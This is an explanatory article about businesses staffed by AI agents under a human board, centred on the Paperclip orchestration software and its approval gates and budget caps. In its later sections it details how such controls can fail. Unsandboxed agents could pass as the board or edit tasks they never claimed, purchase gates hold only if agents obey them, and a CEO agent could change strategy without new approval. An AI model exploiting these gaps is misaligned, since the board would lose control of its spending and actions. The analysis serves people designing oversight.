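# Zero-human companies: businesses staffed by AI agents under a human board

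## What is a zero-human company, and where did the idea come from?

A zero-human company is a business with no human employees, where AI agents do both the routine work and the managing. People may still own and direct it. Usually one person, called "the board", sets the goal and approves the larger steps, while agents with titles such as CEO, CTO and CMO (chief executive, technology and marketing officers) do the rest. The phrase spread in early 2026 with Paperclip, free open-source software for running agents as if they were a company's staff.

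In a conference talk that April, Paperclip's creator, Dotta (2026), showed how such a company begins. He started in *Paperclip* with a business idea, a directory of software tools for AI agents that would charge for hosting them. He picked an agent to serve as CEO and added one constraint, that the product would need partnerships with large software firms. The CEO was the only agent at this point, and its first assignment was to hire an engineer and write a hiring plan. It asked for permission to hire a CTO, which Dotta approved, and then wrote a plan to hire the CTO first, engineers next, and sales and marketing last. Dotta approved the plan too and told the agent to continue. When the talk ended, the agents were working on servers, a testing pipeline and the first links to partners' products, but had not launched anything.

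An AI agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Its role consists of the title, instructions, tools, permissions and place in the org chart that someone has given it. Paperclip's documentation also includes a monthly budget and gives "Sarah Chen, Senior Engineer" as an example identity. An AI CTO is defined by these settings and may well run on the same underlying model as another agent in the company. Orchestration software such as Paperclip stores the org chart and tasks, starts the agents, and records their actions and costs. The human board is whoever sets the goal, approves certain requests and can stop any agent. It is usually one person and need not be a board in the legal sense.

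### Four things the phrase can mean

"Zero-human" might mean that a business has no employees, that no human does its routine work, that no human makes its decisions, or that no human owns it. Writers switch between these meanings. On 3 March 2026, the day before Paperclip's release, DeVaul and GLaDOS (2026) called the phrase a "catch-all" in *Zero Human Companies & AI-Driven Autonomous Businesses*. They placed its uses on a scale from full autonomy to teams of two to five people with AI help. In between are businesses in which one or a few people approve major decisions while agents handle 90 per cent or more of the execution. The scale is useful, but it measures only how much people do. It doesn't show whom the business employs or who owns it, and a business with no employees can still have many human owners.

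Having no employees is the weakest test of whether a company is zero-human. IMD's *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees* reports that the delivery platform DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. If DoorDash eliminated all 23,700 jobs, it would have no employees, but eight million people would still work for it.

A solo founder who uses agents passes the employment test by definition but often fails the others. DeVaul and GLaDOS describe Aaron Sneed, who runs a defence-technology business in Florida with fifteen custom chatbots in roles such as chief of staff, legal and finance. Sneed estimates that they save him 20 hours a week. That is a lot of work he would otherwise do himself, but there is no sign that they do all of it. Ben Broca has gone further. According to Reworked, he has no employees at Polsia, a service that manages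 more than 1,100 "autonomous companies", each with an AI CEO that runs a nightly cycle of strategy, execution and reporting. Software makes many of the everyday decisions in those companies as well as doing the work, though Broca still has Polsia to run.

Fathom AI, a firm in Austin with three people and twelve agents, is an odder case because, on a strict reading, it may have no employees. It is a partnership, and partners are not ordinarily employees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet the AI founders using agents to build instantly profitable 3-person companies*, sensibly calls it a three-person company. Fathom sells software that shows sales representatives in medical aesthetics which nearby clinics suit their products. Lichtenberg reports that one agent handles customer support for a national sales force and another runs every two hours to scan the competition and file a briefing. A client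 told him that a representative who phoned with a problem came away believing the voice on the line was Ben Hooten, the chief executive. Agents do a good deal of the routine work, but people do some too. Hooten builds tools, and Sam Brown, the president, manages the finances. People also make the large decisions, such as turning down a venture-capital investment when the terms were all but settled. Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) use as their main example in *AI is the Strategy*, is similar. It has three founders, more than twenty agents and a plan to grow without hiring anyone else.

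The term "zero-human company" best fits a business whose only human sits on the board. Zero Human Corp began on 18 February 2026 with eleven agents, a shared task queue in place of meetings, and one board member who, by its own account, sets direction and carries out none of the work. It has no employees, and agents do nearly all the routine work. *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* reports that every channel through which the company hoped to earn money needed the human to unlock it first: live payments, social-media credentials, domains for sending email, and accounts on other platforms. These were small chores, but the agents could not complete them on their own. The board member also makes decisions by setting direction, so "zero-human" describes the company's labour but not its governance.

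All of these businesses have a human who makes decisions, and it is hard to say what a company without one would look like. Bohnsack and de Wet compare "autonomous business models" to self-driving cars. The car does the driving, but a person can still choose the destination and intervene in an emergency. Similarly, a firm's owners would still set its goals and constraints. A company with no human decision-maker would be like a car that also chose its destination. Removing human owners would go a step further. IMD raises the possibility of an "algorithmic corporation" that follows a core mission, which outsiders may or may not be able to see.

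The definition at the start of this section is therefore the workable one. A zero-human company has no employees, and agents do both the routine work and the management, though people may own and steer the business. Zero Human Corp meets this definition, but Fathom does not. A solo founder's company meets it only if the founder leaves the routine work and the management to agents.

### The one-human objection

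Many engineers find the name dishonest. In *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans*, a September 2026 episode of the podcast DevOps Paradox, Viktor Farcic says it is cheating to call a company with a founder "zero-human", because it has one human. His co-host, Darin Pope, adds that somebody has to step in when the AI marketing chief invents things in its marketing material. Farcic accepts a comparison with "serverless" computing, the trade name for cloud services that still run on servers, though customers do not see or look after them.

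Businesses that call themselves zero-human use the label to describe who does the work. A Polish consultancy named Zero Human says on its website that it is "Backed by a Human (Just One)". That human, the entrepreneur Damian Strzelczyk, provides the infrastructure, makes introductions and signs contracts, while agents with names like Nova and Cortex handle strategy, delivery and marketing. Zero Human Corp is also open about having a human who sets direction while agents carry out the work.

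This answer is right about how people use the phrase, but it is less good as a defence of any particular company. "Serverless" is an acceptable word because the customer has no server work left to do. By the same standard, "zero-human" is acceptable only where the human has stopped working. Strzelczyk's case is doubtful, because opening doors for a consultancy is sales work. Farcic does not object to doing much more with fewer people. He disagrees with the enthusiasts partly about the word and partly about how much the remaining person has to do. The second is a question of fact that only the record of actual companies can settle.

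### From DAOs to Paperclip

The idea of a company that runs itself predates the language models that now staff such companies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out an influential version in a May 2014 essay, *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014). He defined a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, as an entity that lives on the internet, holds its own capital and in some way makes its own decisions, but hires people for tasks it cannot do. He summarised this as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". If human members made the decisions through rules written in code, he called the organisation decentralised but not autonomous.

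Buterin arranged these entities on a grid according to whether people or machines are at the centre and whether people or machines are at the edges. Ordinary organisations have people in both places, and a full artificial intelligence has machines in both. He called the combination of people at the centre and machines at the edges "plain old robots". Dotta's demonstration company belongs in that category, at least at first. Its software asked a person for permission to hire more software, whereas Buterin had pictured software that hires people. The classification is not quite stable, however, because making a decision and controlling all the information behind it are hard to tell apart, as Buterin also observed. If a board knows only what its agents have written for it and approves whatever they propose, the agents are partly at the centre, even though the org chart hasn't changed.

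In the same essay, Buterin described the purest version of a company without an owner, a program that sells computing services from one rented server, uses its profits to rent others and copies itself onto them. He noted that no human even needs to know that such an agent exists. Many DAOs, by contrast, put decisions to a vote of their token holders, so by his 2014 definitions they look less autonomous than their name suggests. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that he considers this design inefficient and vulnerable to capture.

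The job titles came from research on language models in 2023. In *CAMEL*, Guohao Li and colleagues (2023) had one copy of a chat model give instructions and another carry them out, so that a "stock trader" might direct a "Python programmer" in building a trading program. A person supplied only the idea and the roles. In *Communicative Agents for Software Development*, Chen Qian and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to a "virtual software company" called ChatDev. Its agents included a CEO, a CTO, programmers, reviewers and testers, who talked in pairs through the stages of design, coding and testing. In *MetaGPT*, Sirui Hong and colleagues (2023) made their agents product managers, architects, project managers and engineers, and had them pass one another written requirements and designs, as an office with standard procedures would. None of these systems ran a real business. ChatDev,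 for example, had no customers or bank account, and its agents' work ended when the program was finished.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, popularised a different idea, the one-person company worth a billion dollars. IMD discusses his prediction and asks whether such a company would need even that one person. Removing the founder is a different kind of change from removing the staff, because the founder has the idea and answers for the result.

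The phrase was in use by July 2024, when a web essay titled *The Coming Rise of the Zero-Humans Company* was already online. The essay describes a business that "AI Workers" research, build, market and finance without a single human employee, though it still has an owner, who follows its progress on a dashboard. Unlike later versions of the idea, the essay proposes a flat organisation with one AI at the centre, and presents freedom from layers of management as one of the great advantages of doing without people. Paperclip restored those layers. Companies worked out long ago who reports to whom and who approves what, and its makers write that "Paperclip applies the same machinery to agents."

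Dotta dates Paperclip's release to 4 March 2026. Zero Human Corp had already been running for two weeks, so the software spread the phrase but did not coin it. In the talk, recorded on 8 April, Dotta reported that the project had passed 40,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects to bookmark them. The firm that makes Paperclip is not a zero-human company and does not claim to be. It describes itself as a small team that hires people. A company of agents plans, builds, reviews and ships much of the software, while humans set direction and approve what goes out.

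Paperclip's first slogan was "Open-source orchestration for zero-human companies", and it said on its early homepage that with Paperclip "your business runs itself". By 21 April it was calling itself "The human control plane for AI labor". An app store listing from late May, Umbrel's *Paperclip*, used the line "A team of AI agents for every person", and by November 2026 the homepage had a similar line, "A team of agents for every person". In March the homepage offered to take the user "from zero to autonomous company" with one command, but in November it described the same command as hiring "a team of agents". The setup guide, which had once ended with the user's first company, now ended with a first agent team. Paperclip still told users in November, as it had in March, "You operate as the board of directors."

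## How does a goal become work done by CEO, CTO and CMO agents?

A goal becomes work through an exchange between ordinary software and language models. The software decides when each agent runs and which agent owns a task. The models read the goal, make plans, write the code or marketing copy, and judge when a job is finished. Paperclip is a well-documented case because its design documents are open. Its build specification is dated 17 February 2026, about two weeks before the release (Paperclip, 2026), and a copy is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The specification covers only the first version. Paperclip numbers its releases by date and had reached v2026.722.0 by July, according to its *Documentation Changelog*, so details are best checked in the project's repository.

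Phung explains in *Paperclip Deep Dive*, a guide to the code for other developers, that Paperclip controls what an agent works on, while the framework used to build the agent controls how it thinks. Paperclip can start an agent, check its status and cancel it, but treats everything in between as a black box. It gives the CEO default instructions, but the plan comes from whichever model the user has chosen for that role, and a poor plan passes through the system as easily as a good one.

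### What makes an agent a CTO

Paperclip stores each agent, such as a CTO, as one row in a database table. According to its specification, the row holds the agent's title, place in the org chart, monthly budget, spending so far and a description of its capabilities. It also holds the name and settings of the program that runs the agent. Paperclip connects to that program through a small piece of code called an adapter. The first version had two adapters, one that starts a program on the user's computer and one that sends a request to a server elsewhere. Phung lists later adapters, including ones for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A CTO that runs on one firm's model can therefore report to a CEO that runs on another's.

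An agent's title has little effect by itself. The chief executive and the most junior engineer are stored in the same table with the same fields, and "CTO" is just text in one of them. The specification does attach a few powers to rank. The CEO has to submit the company's first strategy to the board, and a manager may set budgets for the agents below it. Otherwise, an agent acts as a CTO because its instructions tell it to, and because other agents read its title and capabilities when they choose someone for a task.

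A CTO agent manages other agents largely because its instructions tell it to, since its title and place in the org chart give it little reason to do so. The CTO instructions that one operator keeps on git.freno.me tell the agent to fetch every open task, look for blocked tasks it can free, flag any that have been in progress for too long, and move work to an agent better suited to it.

### Reporting lines and the goal chain

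Every agent except the one at the top has exactly one manager, and the software rejects any change that would create a circular reporting line. A designer, for example, must report to either the CTO or the CMO, not both. An agent that gets stuck therefore always has one specific agent to turn to, and the problem can move up the line to the CEO and then the board.

The tree doesn't restrict who may ask whom for work. Every agent can see all of the company's tasks, and according to Phung, any agent can create a task for any other. The CMO could ask a back-end engineer for a pricing page without going through the CTO. Paperclip instructs every agent not to cancel such a request. The engineer can do the job, mark it as blocked or pass it to its own manager.

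Every task must also trace back to a goal. A company has at least one top-level goal, such as a revenue target, and may have narrower goals for teams or individual agents. A task can be linked to a goal directly, through a project, or through a parent task. An agent assigned to "write the launch email" can trace that task through the launch campaign and the marketing project to the revenue target. Paperclip claims in its README, the introduction on its code page, that this chain means an agent "always knows what to do and why".

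The software can check that a task is linked to a goal, but it cannot tell whether the task helps. A CMO agent could attach a month of pointless posts to the revenue goal without breaking any rule. The chain of links is more dependable as a record. A person who wonders why an agent did a task can follow the links upwards to find which agent asked for it. Costs can be traced the same way, according to Phung, because an engineer's spending carries a billing code from the task that prompted it.

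Agents communicate only through tasks and the comments on them. Paperclip's first version had no separate chat. To delegate, an agent creates a task, and to report back, it changes the task's status and leaves a comment. Phung explains that this makes everything the agents do visible and replayable. It also makes conversation slow. If an engineer asks the CTO a question, the CTO has to wake to answer it, and the engineer has to wake again to read the answer. Paperclip has since given the comment threads more structure. *v2026.427.0* (2026), released in April, let agents post suggested tasks, short questionnaires and confirmation requests as cards for the board to answer.

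### What wakes an agent, and what it knows when it wakes

Agents in Paperclip work in heartbeats, short runs in which an agent wakes, checks its tasks, acts and stops. According to a copied Paperclip guide, the software starts the agent's program, gives it the current context, and lets it work until it finishes, runs out of time or receives an order to stop. The software then stores the outcome, the logs and the number of tokens used. If something else calls for the agent during a run, the software merges the new call with the existing ones instead of starting a second copy. The sample settings in the specification allow 15 minutes for a run.

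Paperclip's *Heartbeats & Routines* lists four triggers:

- a timer reaches its interval
- someone assigns the agent a task or comments on one it already has
- a person presses a button, or another agent hands over work
- a routine, meaning a recurring job such as a Monday sales summary, creates a task for the agent

Only the timer wakes an agent when nothing has happened. Paperclip now switches it off for new agents, although the early README described scheduled heartbeats as part of the default. The change saves tokens, because five agents that each wake every five minutes make sixty runs an hour, and most of those runs would use tokens when there was nothing to do. With the timer off, an agent can still wake for an assignment or a comment, but pausing the agent blocks all four triggers.

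An agent receives little information when it wakes. Paperclip's *How Agents Work* lists the agent's own ID, the company's ID, the run's ID, the server's address and a short-lived key. If a particular event caused the wake, the agent also gets the task, the reason, and the relevant comment or board decision. The specification calls this minimal version "thin" context and makes it the default. A "fat" version adds the agent's current assignments, a summary of the goal, the state of the budget and recent comments. By July, according to Paperclip's *Agents that work between your prompts*, the agent also received whatever had changed, so it didn't have to reread the history.

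Paperclip's *Heartbeat Protocol* then prescribes the steps the agent follows. The agent looks up its own record, which includes its role, its chain of managers and its budget. It deals with any decision the board has made, then fetches its list of tasks and picks one, preferring work it has already begun. It claims the task, then reads the description, the comments and the parent tasks to learn the task's purpose before doing the work. Before stopping, it updates the task's status, explains what it did, and creates subtasks for the agents that report to it if needed. An agent with no assignments stops, because its instructions forbid it to look for unassigned work. A task that a manager forgets to assign may therefore not be started until the manager or a person notices it.

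The model retains nothing between runs, so the adapter saves an identifier for the agent's conversation and reopens that conversation at the next wake. Phung names Claude Code and Codex as programs that support this, and notes that an operator can reset a conversation whose contents are outdated. In programs without this feature, the agent has to work out where it left off from the task and the comments on it.

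Even a restored conversation covers only what that one agent did, so the CTO does not inherit the engineer's memory. If the engineer tried one database, found it too slow and chose another, the CTO learns of it only if the engineer left the reason in a comment, a document or the code. Paperclip therefore instructs each agent to record its progress and the next action before it stops. The CEO checklist reproduced on paperclipai-info.pages.dev, an unofficial site, also includes filing lasting facts by subject and adding timeline entries to a dated memory file before stopping.

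### How an agent claims a task

Before an agent starts on a task, it must check the task out, which means claiming it. Two agents may wake for the same task at almost the same moment. If each saw that the task was free and then claimed it in a separate step, both would end up with a claim to it. Paperclip avoids this by combining the two steps into one.

An agent claims a task through a single update to one row of the database. The update makes the agent the task's owner and marks the task as in progress, but only if the task still has a status from which work can begin and no other agent owns it. If two agents try to claim the same task, the database handles their updates one after the other. The first update gives the task an owner, so the second fails the condition and changes nothing. The software then returns a 409 conflict error with the task's current owner and status. Paperclip instructs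 agents never to retry after a 409 and to pick a different task.

This works well for the problem it addresses, but it locks only the task's database row, so agents can still duplicate work. If the CEO creates a task called "build a sign-up page" and the CMO creates "make a landing page with registration", two agents can claim one each and build much the same thing. A greater weakness is that the lock works only if agents follow the instruction to check out a task before doing any work. Phung points out that agents on the user's own computer run without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a program can reach. Such an agent could edit the files for a task it never claimed. In an April release, Paperclip made the software claim the task automatically when a comment wakes an agent. It made the change for speed, but the change also removes a step the agent could miss.

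### A note-taking app, from goal to blocked task

Paperclip's README gives the example goal "Build the #1 AI note-taking app to $1M MRR," where MRR means monthly recurring revenue. The user then hires a team, approves a strategy and presses go. The official guides give enough detail to infer what would happen next.

Suppose a board enters this goal and creates a CEO. On its first heartbeat, the CEO finds the goal, its own instructions and an otherwise empty company. According to Paperclip's *Watching Agents Work*, this run typically takes a few minutes and almost always ends in a strategy proposal, which contains the CEO's interpretation of the goal, a set of projects, the first tasks and the team it wants. The model has to generate all of this content. For example, the CEO might propose charging $10 a month, which would require 100,000 subscribers, and building a paid version before spending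 anything on advertising. Paperclip doesn't check whether 100,000 subscribers is realistic. It stores the proposal, places it in the board's queue and keeps the CEO from starting work until the board approves.

Once the board approves, the software wakes the CEO again, and the CEO asks to hire a CTO and a CMO. Paperclip's *Delegation* explains that each request states the new agent's name, role, capabilities, program, budget and manager. When the board accepts, the software adds two rows to the table of agents and queues both agents to wake. The CEO then creates a task for each, such as "launch a version that people can pay for" for the CTO and "find the first 1,000 subscribers" for the CMO.

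The assignment wakes the CTO. It can see its own role, the new task and the revenue goal above it, but there are no comments yet and it has no earlier conversation to reopen. It decides the job is too large for one run and asks for two engineers. After another approval, it assigns work on the editor to one and subscription payments to the other, and links both subtasks to its own task and to the goal. Meanwhile, the CMO hires a writer for the launch announcement. The announcement shouldn't be published before the product exists, so the CMO lists the CTO's task as a blocker. The software will wake the writer when the CTO's task is done.

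Then the engineer working on payments discovers that the company has no account with a payment processor. It sets its task to "blocked", writes a comment saying what is missing and who needs to act, and creates a task for the CTO to deal with it. The CTO wakes, reads the comment and finds that it cannot open an account either. It passes the problem to the CEO, and the CEO asks the board.

The request passes through two managers because the top-ranked rule in Paperclip's instructions is that an agent must never ask a human to do something another agent could do. The rule keeps trivial questions from reaching the board, but when only a person can help, as here, it adds two runs and some delay. The obstacle is realistic, since Zero Human Corp also needed its human's help with live payments.

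How the agents recorded the problem determines whether the engineer resumes work automatically after the board opens the account. If the engineer's task formally lists "open a payment account" as its blocker, the software wakes the engineer as soon as that task is done. If the engineer mentioned the account only in a comment, the software has no link to follow, and somebody has to reply or reassign the task. The software doesn't count a cancelled blocker as resolved, so if someone cancels the blocking task, the engineer keeps waiting until someone removes or replaces it.

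When both engineers have finished, the software wakes the CTO to look at the parent task. The software checks only that every subtask has closed, so it would also wake the CTO if the engineers' tasks had been cancelled. The CTO has to work out whether there is now a note-taking app that people can pay for.

### Where the process stalls

Hands-on accounts suggest that this setup can do much of the work on a small software project. In *Paperclip*, a blog post of 28 March 2026 named after the software, Neil Haddley (2026) set up a multiplayer gaming company with a CEO that ran on Claude Code. Within minutes the CEO wrote a hiring plan, requested a "founding engineer" and created eight tasks. Haddley approved the engineer, which built the service that lets players share a room, then a trivia game, then a web version that users could install on a phone. When Haddley asked to put the platform online,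 the CEO wrote a deployment plan and delegated the technical work to the engineer. After a few hours the game was live on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Haddley had not written any code.

Haddley still provided much of the direction. He asked for the game to be put online, and his next request was for a tic-tac-toe game. He also started the first version on his own machine and tested it by playing both sides in two browser windows. The company's mission was a slogan, "Any group. Any screen. Anywhere. Play together," which set no target for the CEO. The company had two agents, neither of them a CMO, and the post mentions no outside players. The trial is good evidence that a CEO agent can split up a programming job and delegate it, but it provides very little evidence about marketing or about what the CEO would have done next if Haddley had stopped adding tasks.

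According to Paperclip's official troubleshooting pages, the most common reason a CEO creates no tasks is that the human has not yet approved its strategy. A CEO may also assign every task to itself, which Paperclip treats as normal in a company that has not yet hired anyone else. Paperclip also warns that a CEO may skip agents whose heartbeats are off, on the grounds that they cannot pick up work. This is confusing because in *Heartbeats & Routines* Paperclip recommends keeping the timer off for most agents and says that assignments will wake them anyway. If a CEO agent skips agents for this reason, the recommended setting could delay delegation.

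Agents can also stall during a run. Paperclip's *Debug a stuck heartbeat* covers agents that run out of time or memory because someone gave them too much to do in one heartbeat. It recommends splitting the task. It also covers agents that post the same "blocked" comment every time they wake. An agent may keep commenting for a few seconds after the board cancels its task, because it is still working from information from before the cancellation.

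A run can succeed without achieving anything, because Paperclip counts a run as successful if the agent's program ends without an error. After two such runs with no visible progress on a task, Paperclip delays further attempts to restart it, at first by two minutes and eventually by up to thirty. A new comment or other activity on the task lifts the delay. The delay stops an agent from using up its budget, but Paperclip judges progress by signs it can detect, such as changes to the task's record, so an agent that keeps adding confident but useless comments would appear to be making progress.

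The specification originally left people to rescue stalled work and ruled out reassigning it automatically. Paperclip moved away from that approach within months. In April, *v2026.428.0* (2026) added a review that flags stalled work. In May, *v2026.513.0* (2026) gave each stalled task a recovery action with an owner and evidence, and added a separate inbox for blocked work. By July, Paperclip was advertising "watchdogs" that detect when a long run has stopped or is looping, then restart it or report exactly where it stopped. Paperclip has not published figures alongside these features, but its work on the problem over three months of releases suggests that stalled work is not rare.

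### Boletus, where managers check the work

Boletus is a smaller open-source framework that has the same three executives but gives them a clearer role in quality control. According to the project's description, the user sends the CEO a business plan through Slack, the workplace chat service, and the CEO breaks it into tasks on a shared board. The CTO hires developers and testers, and the CMO hires writers and designers. These workers claim tasks and check their own results before reporting to the CTO or CMO, who approves the output or rejects it with feedback. A task is not complete until this review is over, and a finished coding task automatically triggers a testing task.

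Paperclip can do something similar, but the user has to set it up by naming a reviewer for a task. The software then rejects a decision from anyone else. According to Paperclip's README, users should also bring their own process for reviewing code. In Boletus, the manager's review is a standard step. Boletus is also designed to catch tasks that repeat earlier ones in different words, which Paperclip's checkout would let through.

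Paperclip and Boletus differ more sharply over hiring. In Paperclip's specification, an agent has to ask the board for a new agent. In Boletus, the CEO agent only has to message "@sales_rep" asking for a list of 50 target companies, and the software creates a sales representative and gives it the task. The owner can see the new agent in Slack but does not have to approve it, so the main check on a new agent is another agent's judgement.

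## What can the human board do, and which of its powers does the software enforce?

Besides approving new agents, Paperclip's board can approve the CEO's first strategy, set budgets, reassign tasks and stop any agent at any time. On its homepage, Paperclip calls this "full control over every agent in the org". Whether the board has full control depends on what would happen if an agent didn't cooperate. Some of the board's limits are software-enforced, meaning the orchestration software applies them whatever the agent does. Others are instruction-based, meaning they are written into the agent's instructions and hold only if the agent follows them.

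### Who may do what

The specification for Paperclip's first version divides the powers as follows:

| Action | Board | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create a company | Yes | No |
| Hire an agent | Yes, directly | Only by request |
| Approve hires and the first strategy | Yes | No |
| Pause or resume an agent | Yes | No |
| Terminate an agent | Yes, permanently | No |
| Create or update a task | Yes | Yes |
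| Force a task onto another agent | Yes | Limited |
| Set the company's budget | Yes | No |
| Set an agent's budget | Yes | Only for agents below it |

The board can use these powers without waiting for a request. Termination is irreversible, so Paperclip's *Approvals*, a guide for board members, advises pausing any agent the board might want back. Agents can make some budget decisions themselves. Under these rules, a CTO could raise each of its engineers' budgets from $30 a month to $60 without asking the board, though the company's overall budget would still apply.

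The software tells the board and the agents apart by their credentials. Each agent has a key tied to itself and its company, and the software refuses board actions from that key, so an agent can't approve its own request for an assistant. This separation looks weaker on a single user's own computer, where the first version had an "implicit board" (the specification's term), with no sign-in for the human. Agents on the same machine run without a sandbox, so one that left out its key might be able to pass as the board. One of Paperclip's April releases tightened the authorisation on approval requests, according to Open Orchestrators, a site that follows this kind of software.

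### The life of a hiring request

An approval gate is a point at which an agent must wait for the board's decision before continuing. Suppose the CTO of the note-taking company wants a back-end engineer. It submits a request with a monthly budget, which is $50 in the example in Paperclip's *Handle board approvals for hires*. The software creates a pending record for the engineer, which has no key and can't run until the board decides.

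The board finds the request in its queue and can approve it, reject it or ask for a revision. If the board approves, the software activates the engineer, sets the $50 cap and wakes the CTO to carry on. If the board rejects the request, the software terminates the draft engineer, and the CTO won't ask again unless someone tells it to. If the board likes the idea but thinks $50 is too much, it can send the request back with a note. The CTO then changes the figure to $30 and resubmits the request to the queue. The board can ask for as many revisions as it wants. In the first version, it could only approve, reject or cancel.

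A request for revision can easily stall. Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money* explains that an approval or a rejection wakes the agent, but a request for revision does not, so the agent finds the board's note at its next heartbeat. New agents now have their timer switched off, so that heartbeat may not come until somebody comments on the task.

The software enforces the hiring gate only while a company setting is on, which it is by default, according to the homepage. If a user switches it off, new agents start work at once. An imported company brings its own setting, so a user who downloads a ready-made company could have no hiring gate without having chosen that. Paperclip advises checking the setting. The gate also covers only agents registered in Paperclip. If an agent's program starts its own helpers during a run, they don't appear in the org chart and nobody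 has to approve them.

### The first strategy and later ones

The software also enforces the strategy gate. The CEO can draft tasks while it waits for the board's approval, but it could not start them even if it ignored its instructions.

The restriction ends once the board approves that strategy. The first version's specification doesn't require the CEO to seek approval again when it changes direction. The board might approve a plan to sell the note-taking app to students at $10 a month, and six weeks later the CEO might decide to build a version for law firms instead. It could create and assign the tasks for that version without new approval. The board would find out if it read the tasks, or if it received a hiring request because the new plan needed more staff. Paperclip states on its homepage that the CEO can't execute a strategy the board hasn't reviewed, but the specification guarantees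 this only for the first strategy.

Later releases let the board review subsequent plans. By July, Paperclip's *Human control at agent speed* described approvals that apply to one version of a plan and lapse if the plan changes. This stops an agent from getting approval for a modest plan and then expanding it under the same approval. But these approvals require a written plan, and a CEO that drifts towards law firms one task at a time may never write one. A board that wants to see every change of direction has to say so in the CEO's instructions or attach approvals to particular tasks.

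The software enforces approvals attached to tasks, a feature added in an April release. According to Paperclip's *Execution Policy*, a task can have an approver as well as a reviewer. When the agent doing the work tries to mark the task as done, the software instead marks it "in review" and sends it to the reviewer. The reviewer has to leave a comment with any decision, and an agent can't review its own work. If the reviewer wants changes, the task goes back to the agent that did it and later returns to the same reviewer.

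However, this gate controls only when the task can close, and the agent may already have acted by then. If the board names itself as approver for a task called "publish the launch announcement", the writer could publish the announcement before trying to close the task, and the board would be asked to approve something already public. A careful user would make drafting and publishing separate tasks, require approval for the draft, and give the publishing password only to the agent that publishes. That should work reasonably well, though much of the protection would come from the password.

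### The gate on spending money

A purchase happens outside Paperclip, so the board has to rely on the agent to ask first. In the spending guide, Paperclip offers a sample rule for the agent's instructions. The agent must stop and request approval before any of the following:

- a one-off purchase of $25 or more
- a new subscription at any price
- a payment to a supplier that isn't on an approved list
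- a switch to a model that costs more than twice as much per token

The guide gives the example of an agent requesting a hosting plan at $20 a month. The agent sends the board the price, the reason, the risks and the alternatives it considered, then marks its task as blocked and stops. If the board approves, the software wakes the agent, which buys the plan and resumes work. If the board says no, the agent drops the purchase and notes the reason on the task. The board sees these requests in the same queue as hiring requests, with the same buttons.

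The resemblance is misleading, because the software holds back a new hire but not a payment. Paperclip's makers say in the guide: "There is no interceptor on the OpenAI client." To block purchases itself, the software would have to check every web request the agent makes, every command it runs and every change it makes to files that hold credentials, and it does none of this. The makers acknowledge that a model that ignores its instructions can bypass the gate, and so can an agent imported from another company. The rule is still worth having, because many unwanted purchases would probably come from agents that didn't know the board would object, and a clear instruction deals with those.

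This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Paperclip's approvals guide that the software pauses for sign-off "before any agent takes a consequential action". Signing a year's contract with a supplier and emailing every customer are both consequential, but Paperclip doesn't pause before either unless the agent stops and asks. The marketing claim that "100% of external actions can require sign-off" is easier to defend, since a user can write such a requirement into the instructions, but it works only if the agent obeys it.

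Paperclip describes its controls more accurately in its homepage FAQ, where it says they cover what agents can do "to modify Paperclip" and leaves users responsible for securing the agents. Hires, task statuses and budgets are all entries in Paperclip's own database, so the software can block changes to them. It can't block an agent's actions in the same way at a bank, on a mail server or on a social network.

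GitLab is testing a feature on its software-development platform, *Agent tool governance*, that checks an administrator's rules just before an agent uses a tool. It sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete. A similar check would be hard to add to Paperclip, because Paperclip accepts almost any agent program and leaves the choice of tools to the user.

### The budget cap in numbers

The board's main protection against runaway model costs is the budget cap, a monthly limit on an agent's spending. The homepage shows a CEO agent with a cap of $60. At 80 per cent of the cap ($48), the software records a warning and the agent keeps working. At $60, the software pauses the agent, cancels its queued and running work, and blocks new runs. The agent's tasks stay assigned to it.

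The CEO can still exceed its $60 cap. According to Paperclip's *cost reporting*, the adapter reads the cost of a run from the agent's output after the run finishes. If the CEO has spent $58, the software allows another run, and if that run costs $5, the total reaches $63 before the software pauses the agent. Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run* gives a similar example, in which a $6 run takes an agent with a $50 cap from $47 to $53.

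An agent limited to one run at a time, as in the first version, can exceed its own cap by at most the cost of that run. Spending can exceed a company-wide cap by more, because several agents may be working at once. The six agents on the homepage have budgets totaling $240. Suppose the company's cap is also $240, recorded spending is $239, and all six agents are in the middle of runs that would cost $4 each. Spending could reach $239 + 6 × $4 = $263. The total would probably be somewhat lower, because the first run to finish would take the company over its cap and the software would cancel the others.

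These sums are small, and Paperclip sensibly advises choosing a cap that leaves room for one last run. A single very expensive run would be more serious, because the cap doesn't limit what one run can cost, and the time limit on runs does so only indirectly. Paperclip's user guide to spending, *Costs*, is therefore wrong to promise that an agent "won't spend a cent beyond what you allow".

The monthly reset can matter more than the overshoot. Paperclip's *Set a monthly budget and enforce it* says the software resets recorded spending to zero at midnight UTC on the first of each month and resumes any agent it paused only because of its budget. A CEO agent stuck in a loop could spend $60 on 31 March and another $60 on 1 April without anyone having looked at the loop in between. To prevent this, the board must also pause the agent by hand.

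Caps are also optional. A new hire gets one only if the request includes a budget, and a user can choose a cap that warns without pausing. A copy of Paperclip's documentation from March states that agents can update their own budgets, which would make their caps nearly voluntary. By November, the official budget page stated that only a human board user could raise a cap.

For some agents the cap never takes effect. When an agent runs on a flat-rate Claude or ChatGPT subscription, Paperclip records each run as costing $0. An agent with a $60 cap could then work all month without reaching the $48 warning, and only the subscription's own usage limits would slow it down. When Paperclip has a run's token count but not its cost, it marks the usage as "unpriced". This is more accurate than recording $0, but the usage still doesn't count toward the cap.

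### Would the cap catch an unauthorised purchase?

For most purchases, the cap does not appear to work as a backup for the spending gate, although Paperclip's spending guide presents it as one. According to the guide, if an agent buys something without permission, the cap should catch the purchase and pause the agent.

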